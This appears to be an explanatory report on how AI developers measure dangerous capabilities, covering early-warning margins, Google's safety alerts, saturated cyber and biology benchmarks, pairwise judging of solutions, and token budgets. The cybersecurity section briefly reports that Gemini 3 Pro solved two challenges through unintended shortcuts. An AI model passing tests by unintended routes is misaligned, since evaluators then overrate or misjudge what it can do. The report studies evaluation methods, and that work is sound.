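If models improve by one logit every six months, preparation takes six months, tests are three months apart and the standard error is 0.28, the margin is 1.96 logits. The early-warning score should therefore be about two logits below the threshold. The 50 easier questions are most precise at that point, so they are the better choice for giving warning, even though they were the worse choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

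A lower cut score is attractive mainly because it moves the decision to a part of the scale where questions are easier to write, experts agree on the answers, and models' scores haven't yet bunched together at the top.

The margin also depends on a forecast of r, so it can fail if that forecast is wrong. If progress doubles in speed and the developer has bad luck on one test, a two-logit margin leaves less than two months to prepare instead of six. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may test more often or adjust its warning scores if the rate of progress suggests that the margin has become too small. That helps if Google notices the change early, but a single large jump like Mythos Preview's could use up the whole margin between two tests.

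A wide margin also has drawbacks. If capability grows by one logit every six months, every model the developer builds in the year after the first warning will trigger it again, although none will be over the threshold. The two-logit gap is also a guess, because no one has measured a model at the threshold. If the real gap is four logits, the warnings will continue for two years, and each time the developer will have to decide whether to pay for safeguards it may not need.

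### Google's alerts

Google's cybersecurity alert has stayed on for more than a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro first set it off in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro set it off again that November, as did Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but kept safeguards in place.

The alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has been less steady. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger it. Google initially couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but decided after further analysis that it had not. In September 2025, the company revised its framework to consider expected real-world harm as well as capability. Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold, even though it did significantly better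 on LAB-Bench's biology questions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the alert went off again. Some expert testers got accurate, usable information from the model for every step of two attack scenarios. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level, because average scores in these exercises were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert steered it toward them.

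It also ruled out a lower level, which Google introduced in April 2026 to track significant but less severe risks. So the model set off the alert for the higher level even though the company considered it to be below both levels. The alert may give warning well in advance, or the alert and the lower level may measure different things. A developer would need to know which is true to estimate how much time it has left.

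Google's current framework lets the company raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Some rule like this is necessary because staff will learn to ignore an alert that never stops. But the company has to judge that the model is still far from the critical level, and the alert was meant to catch mistakes in that judgment. A second test centered on the critical level is a better reason to raise the threshold than the first test's failure to predict harm.

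### Questions that most experts can't answer

Once models pass the existing questions, test designers can write harder ones. If the threshold is matching human specialists, the questions only need to be hard enough that specialists fail about half of them. Specialists already fail more than half of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Questions that almost no specialist can answer are useful for measuring how far a model exceeds specialists, or for a threshold that isn't about matching people.

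Such questions can't be calibrated against experts, because placing a question on the same scale as human skill requires some people to get it right and others to get it wrong. Suppose 20 specialists try a question and all fail. Their true success rate could be between zero and about 14%, so the question is probably at least 1.8 logits above their ability, but it might be ten logits above it or have no correct answer. A perfect score has a similar problem, since it puts only a lower limit on the test-taker's ability.

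If a test consists entirely of these questions, the expert baseline is zero, and a model beats the experts by answering one question correctly. The developer therefore can't use the experts' score to choose a cut score.

One way around this is to give the same models both the hard questions and a set that experts can answer. If a model answers half of the expert-level questions correctly but only 5% of the hard ones, the hard ones are about three logits more difficult for that model. This puts both sets on one scale, but the scale measures difficulty for models, which may differ from difficulty for people, as Fithian's analysis of METR's shorter tasks suggests.

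The developer also needs answers that don't depend on what specialists can work out. Unpublished experiments are one possible source. In Anthropic's RNA task, laboratory results supply the answers, whether or not any participant could have predicted them. But each new question of that kind requires another experiment.

### The cost of longer tasks

Long tasks avoid part of this difficulty, because people can do them if they have enough time. The drawback is the price of timing skilled people on them. For 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each task, that takes

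50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

which is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist. At the $150 to $250 an hour that a research scientist in AI and biology earns, the successful attempts alone would cost between $480,000 and $800,000. Recruitment and failed attempts could easily take the total past a million dollars, before anyone has paid for designing the tasks. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had cost about $100,000.

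Long tasks are also slow to produce. If designing and timing them takes six months, then at METR's rate the best models' time horizons will be 2.6 times as long when the tasks are ready. A developer that wants to track the best models therefore has to design tasks for the time horizons it expects by then, and will waste some of the money if it guesses wrong.

A test centered on a capability threshold doesn't have this problem, because the threshold stays fixed as models improve. The developer can build the test years ahead, while every model still fails it. Until models get closer to the threshold, the test gives the developer little useful information, which makes its cost hard to justify inside a company, but the developer avoids building it in a hurry later. The test would need revising only if the developer rewrote the threshold or outside conditions changed, for example if laboratories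 became much cheaper to set up.

### Unsolved problems as tests

Some test makers have stopped using questions with known answers. First Proof collects problems from current mathematical research, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has a section of open problems. Since nobody has published the solutions, models can't have memorized them, and the problems' difficulty isn't limited to what the best human can solve.

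This works where an answer is easier to check than to find. A reader can check a proof line by line, and an attack on a program either takes control of it or doesn't. Anthropic's test on open-source programs relied on this kind of check, so nobody had to write a reference answer first.

A failure on an unsolved problem is hard to interpret, because the problem may be slightly too hard for the model, far too hard, or impossible. Once a solution is published, later models may learn it in training, so their success on that problem would overstate their progress. Test makers can reduce this effect by releasing a batch of problems and giving it to several generations of models at the same time. This shows how the models compare on that day, but the next batch may be easier or harder, so a trend across batches will mix differences in difficulty with differences in ability.

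A more basic objection applies to using unsolved problems to test for weapons capabilities. If a developer asked a model to solve an open problem in designing a new pathogen, a success would create the danger that the threshold is supposed to warn of. The developer would instead have to find a harmless problem that needs the same skills, and then argue that success at one means success at the other.

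### How cybersecurity tests changed in 2026

Cybersecurity was the first field in which evaluators had to replace many of their tests at once. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that AI agents belonging to David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Slater's team had dismissed the benchmarks as "useless". Most of them tested models on narrow puzzles or on finding old software flaws.

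Google had prepared a replacement for its older set of cybersecurity challenges before its models solved nearly all the hard ones. The older set contains 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests a single step of an attack, such as exploiting a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts that Google's experts thought made the work only slightly easier. Google retired its other cybersecurity tests because they added little to this one.

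The scoring made the older set an especially sensitive alarm. Google gave models 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would solve a challenge 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. The number of attempts also varied by model and by challenge, so part of the rise from six to 11 could come from extra attempts.

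The newer set contains 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. A model might have to scout a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges, and Google concluded from this that the model was below the critical level, although it had set off the alert.

Joining steps together makes a test harder, but that alone wouldn't explain that result. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same 11-in-12 chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete about 71% of the attacks, or nine of the 13. The individual steps in the new set must be harder, or a whole attack must require something that separate steps don't, such as planning ahead and recovering from mistakes. If a whole attack does require something more, the new test measures an ability that real attackers need and the old test didn't measure.

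Solving 0 of 13 challenges is good evidence that a model is below the level of the test, and its true success rate on such challenges is probably under 21%. But the score doesn't show how far below the model is, so it can't be used to forecast when a later model will start to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of one set of challenges and none of the other, so challenges of intermediate difficulty would have been the most useful for tracking its successors.

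Anthropic moved in a similar direction, from the puzzles in Cybench to tests that require working exploits against real software, which revealed a jump in ability that Cybench had not shown. Constantin reports that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Because the process would be classified, outsiders could not check whether its tests are centered on the right level of ability.

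## Getting more information from tests that models already pass

In June 2026, Epoch AI looked into why people disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They disagreed partly because many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were close to saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

A harder test would have helped, but building one takes months and can cost more than a million dollars. In the meantime, a developer can get more information from the test it already has. In a pass rate, an elegant solution counts the same as one the model found by chance after hours of trying. The pass rate also leaves out the rest of the record, including the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and how much computing it used.

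### Comparing correct solutions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether that record can predict how a model will do on harder questions. The researchers simulated saturation with existing models, which they grouped by half-year of release. For each group, they took the three most able models from the previous half-year and counted an item as saturated if all three had answered it correctly. They used the remaining items to measure the new models' ability on an IRT scale.

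They then tried to predict that ability from the saturated items alone. Each prediction method could use only correct solutions from the new models, but they could calibrate it on the older models, whose abilities were known. The main test covered 16 new models, from late 2025 and early 2026, in four subjects.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct solutions to the same item and predicts which one came from the more capable model. Suppose that when two older models differ by one unit of ability, the judge picks the stronger one 73% of the time. Those are odds of 2.7 to 1, or one logit. If the judge picks a new model over one of the older ones 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, or two logits, so the estimate puts the new model two units above the older one. The researchers combined many such comparisons into one estimate.

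Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which used only scores, had an error of 1.37, or 5.3 times as much. In units of ability, pairwise judging was typically off by about 0.5 and the baseline by about 1.2.

The other methods were a judge that rated each solution from 1 to 10, a statistical prediction from features such as length and hedging, and one from a numerical summary of the text. None beat the baseline significantly on the researchers' main test, which penalizes confident mistakes. (On squared error alone, the ratings and the text summaries did.)

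The baseline is easy to beat, however. Every new model solved all the items that the methods could use, so the new models all had the same score. The baseline assigned each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and a forecaster who added the usual half-year of progress would probably have done better.

The definition of saturation also helped the judge. Only the three best older models had to solve an item, so weaker models could still fail it. The researchers repeated the analysis using only items that every old and new model in the comparison had solved, which is closer to the problem a developer has with a saturated test:

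| Subject | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Judging error as a share of baseline | Same share when every model solved the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 19% | 49% |

Under the stricter definition, pairwise judging had about half the baseline's error overall, but it did no better than the baseline in science. It remained useful in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools and can reach the same result in very different ways. Science solutions are often short, so there is less to compare.

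How much these errors matter for forecasting depends on how fast models improve. In coding, the strongest model in the early 2026 group was 0.8 units more able than the strongest in the late 2025 group, so the typical error of 0.37 corresponds to about three months of progress. In science, the gain was only 0.2 units, so the typical error of 0.46 corresponds to more than a year of progress. A developer could use the method to compare its models on cybersecurity tasks, but the results give little reason to rely on it for biology question sets.

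The judge may also reward the wrong things. In one physics example, it preferred the stronger model's solution for including a derivation, but missed a mistake in that derivation. Length and writing style alone predicted ability poorly, so the judge must usually pick up on something more. But reading more solutions won't remove any systematic bias it has. In mathematics in early 2026, its predictions got worse as the researchers gave it more items.

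Companies often hide their models' reasoning from outside evaluators, and removing it more than tripled the prediction error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without the reasoning, the judge beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5. Judging half a year's models cost $55 to $105, and in coding and cybersecurity the judge needed only a tenth of the items to beat the baseline.

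### The jump that the judges missed

The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. In mathematics, where the judges were models from late 2024, the average squared error was 0.24 on three new non-reasoning models. It rose to 6.20 on five reasoning models, because the judges underestimated each by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

That error is so large that assuming the reasoning models were only as good as the average model from the previous half-year would have been more accurate. The strongest model's mathematical ability had actually risen by about 1.5 units in six months, more than twice the rise in the six months before.

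The unfamiliar reasoning text may have distorted the judges' verdicts. When the researchers removed it, the error fell to 3.37, but the difference was not statistically significant and the predictions were still poor. Averaging three judges' verdicts helped somewhat, reducing the error for all eight new models from 3.97 to 2.75.

The size of the jump may not have been the main problem. In the late 2025 and early 2026 groups, pairwise judging was about as accurate for models far above the best older model as for those close to it. But in science, it was much less accurate when the old and new models were two half-years apart instead of one. Predicting forward or backward in time made no difference. This suggests the judge has trouble with models that work differently from the ones used to calibrate it, whether they are better or worse.

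By late 2025, the older models used for calibration included reasoning models, and the error in mathematics had fallen to 0.27. The method had recovered only after the jump was over. A developer relying on it in early 2025 would have concluded that the new models were unexceptional and that there was plenty of time to prepare.

Pairwise judging is therefore best suited to tracking steady progress between models of the same kind. A developer knows when it has changed how it trains its models, and could stop relying on reassuring pairwise results until it has tested the new kind of model on harder items. An outside evaluator may not learn of the change until later. Even without a new kind of model, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten past periods across mathematics and science.

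### Finer scores on the RNA task

Another option is to keep the test but score it differently. Anthropic did this with its RNA task, in which models rank sequences and design new ones.

The original scores measure how well a model ranks all the test sequences and how well its single best design performs. Starting with the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic also reported how well a model ranks the top 5% of sequences and the median performance of all its designs, because these scores separate recent models more clearly.

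Suppose two models each propose 100 sequences. One proposes five excellent designs and 95 poor ones, while the other proposes 80 excellent designs. If their best designs were equally good, both models would get the same original score, but the second model's median would be far higher. The second model would also be more useful to a laboratory that could make only a few of the designs.

A model can rank most sequences correctly, and so get a high overall score, by learning what makes a sequence fail. Ranking the top 5% requires telling good sequences from excellent ones, the distinction designers care about most, and such a model may be unable to do that.

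The new scores may also leave more room for improvement. With a larger budget and marked reports from earlier attempts, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 improved on every measure except the original prediction score, which barely changed or fell. But the original score had not reached its ceiling, because Mythos 5.1 improved on it too.

A finer score can also be noisier. The top 5% contains one-twentieth of the sequences, so a ranking score based on it has roughly 4.5 times the random error, other things being equal. It separates models better only if it increases the differences between their scores by more than that factor. Choosing a score because it separates models is also risky, since among enough possible scores, a few will do so by chance. Anthropic's two choices are easier to defend because both measure something that matters in design work.

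Even so, Anthropic kept its cut scores on the original measures, both for consistency with earlier system cards and for fairness to the 57 human participants, who had been rewarded and judged on those measures. A participant trying to produce one outstanding sequence might submit several risky designs and not care if most of them fail. That person's median would be low, and a model could beat it without being the better designer.

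Dyno could perhaps calculate the participants' scores on the top 5% from their old predictions, but it would need new participants for a fair comparison on the median. For now, Anthropic uses the new scores only as qualitative evidence to help judge whether one model is better than another. It uses the older, less sensitive scores to decide whether a model has passed the cut score.

### Counting tokens as well as successes

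Models that solve the same tasks can also differ in how much work they need to solve them. Evaluators usually measure this work in tokens. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt.

Suppose two models each solve 97 of 100 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, but with 2.5 million, one solves 85 and the other 60. The smaller budget moves both scores back to the steep part of the curve, without any new tasks. The models are now about 1.3 logits apart, with a standard error of 0.35.

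In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that it similarly limits models to 2.5 million tokens per cybersecurity task so that it can compare them over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

The limit revealed a small difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Six of the tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 reliably solved five. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. But a difference of one task is weak evidence, and even under the limit there were no harder tasks left to test Mythos Preview.

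Researchers at the institute have also tested whether newer models generally need fewer tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, split progress into three parts:

- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts;
- reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach;
- efficiency, how many tokens it uses to solve them.

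Newer models used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, they were no more reliable than older models but used fewer tokens, so counting tokens revealed a difference that success rates on those tasks did not. Token use didn't change significantly on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Progress came mostly from reach and reliability.

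Tokens per solved task can be misleading if models solve different tasks. For example, an older model might solve 50 easy tasks with a million tokens each, while a newer one solves them with half as many and also solves 50 hard tasks with five million tokens each. The newer model's average is 2.75 million, so the better model looks less efficient. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing models only on tasks that all of them could solve, and the main pattern held. On a saturated test the problem mostly disappears, because every model solves nearly the same tasks.

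A more serious problem is that token use depends on more than ability. A developer can train a model to be brief, and a model may use extra tokens to check its work. Cost is an even less direct measure of ability because prices change. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. This saves customers money, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 could solve harder problems.

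### What a tight budget does to a forecast

A small token budget makes models easier to compare, but it also makes them look less capable than they are. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the length of cybersecurity task the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at tasks lasting 16 hours, and time horizons double every 4.7 months. A forecast based on the smaller budget puts the threshold three doublings, or 14 months, away, while one based on the larger budget puts it less than one month away. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the gap between the two measurements has been widening.

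AISI recommends reporting how success changes with the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen a model fail without learning whether it lacked the skill or needed more tokens.

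More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, which added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they weren't. Curves are therefore comparable only if every model had the same budget, feedback and number of attempts.

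### Where the danger lies on the new scale

Better ways of separating models don't show how dangerous any of them are. If a judge puts a new model 0.8 units above the last one, the developer knows which is stronger and roughly by how much, but not whether a model becomes dangerous one unit higher, four units higher or at a level below both models. AISI likewise says its own measurements can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

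One new method includes human results, which would provide a point of reference. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) takes the best solution an AI agent has found at each token budget, compares it with those of other agents and expert human contestants, and turns the results into Elo ratings. In programming contests, people gained more from extra effort than agents did. A model could therefore match experts on a short task and fall behind them on a long one, so "expert level" would be a different point on the scale for each task length. The scale would also measure only skill at programming contests, and someone would still have to argue that this level of skill makes an attack possible.

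One advantage of token budgets is that a developer can match them to the people described in its threshold. An amateur might be able to pay for a few long attempts, while a team with millions of dollars could pay for thousands. Anthropic could then use the same curve to inform both its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds by reading it at different budgets. This would settle how much computing to allow in the test, but the developer would still have to choose the cut score.

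A developer could also use these methods to apply the results of a slower, more realistic study to a later model. Suppose a laboratory trial finds that one model gives novices little help. If the next model solves the same tasks in much the same way and with similar effort, the trial is still reasonable evidence about it. If the next model is clearly stronger, the developer needs a new trial, because the difference between the two models can't show whether novices would now succeed.
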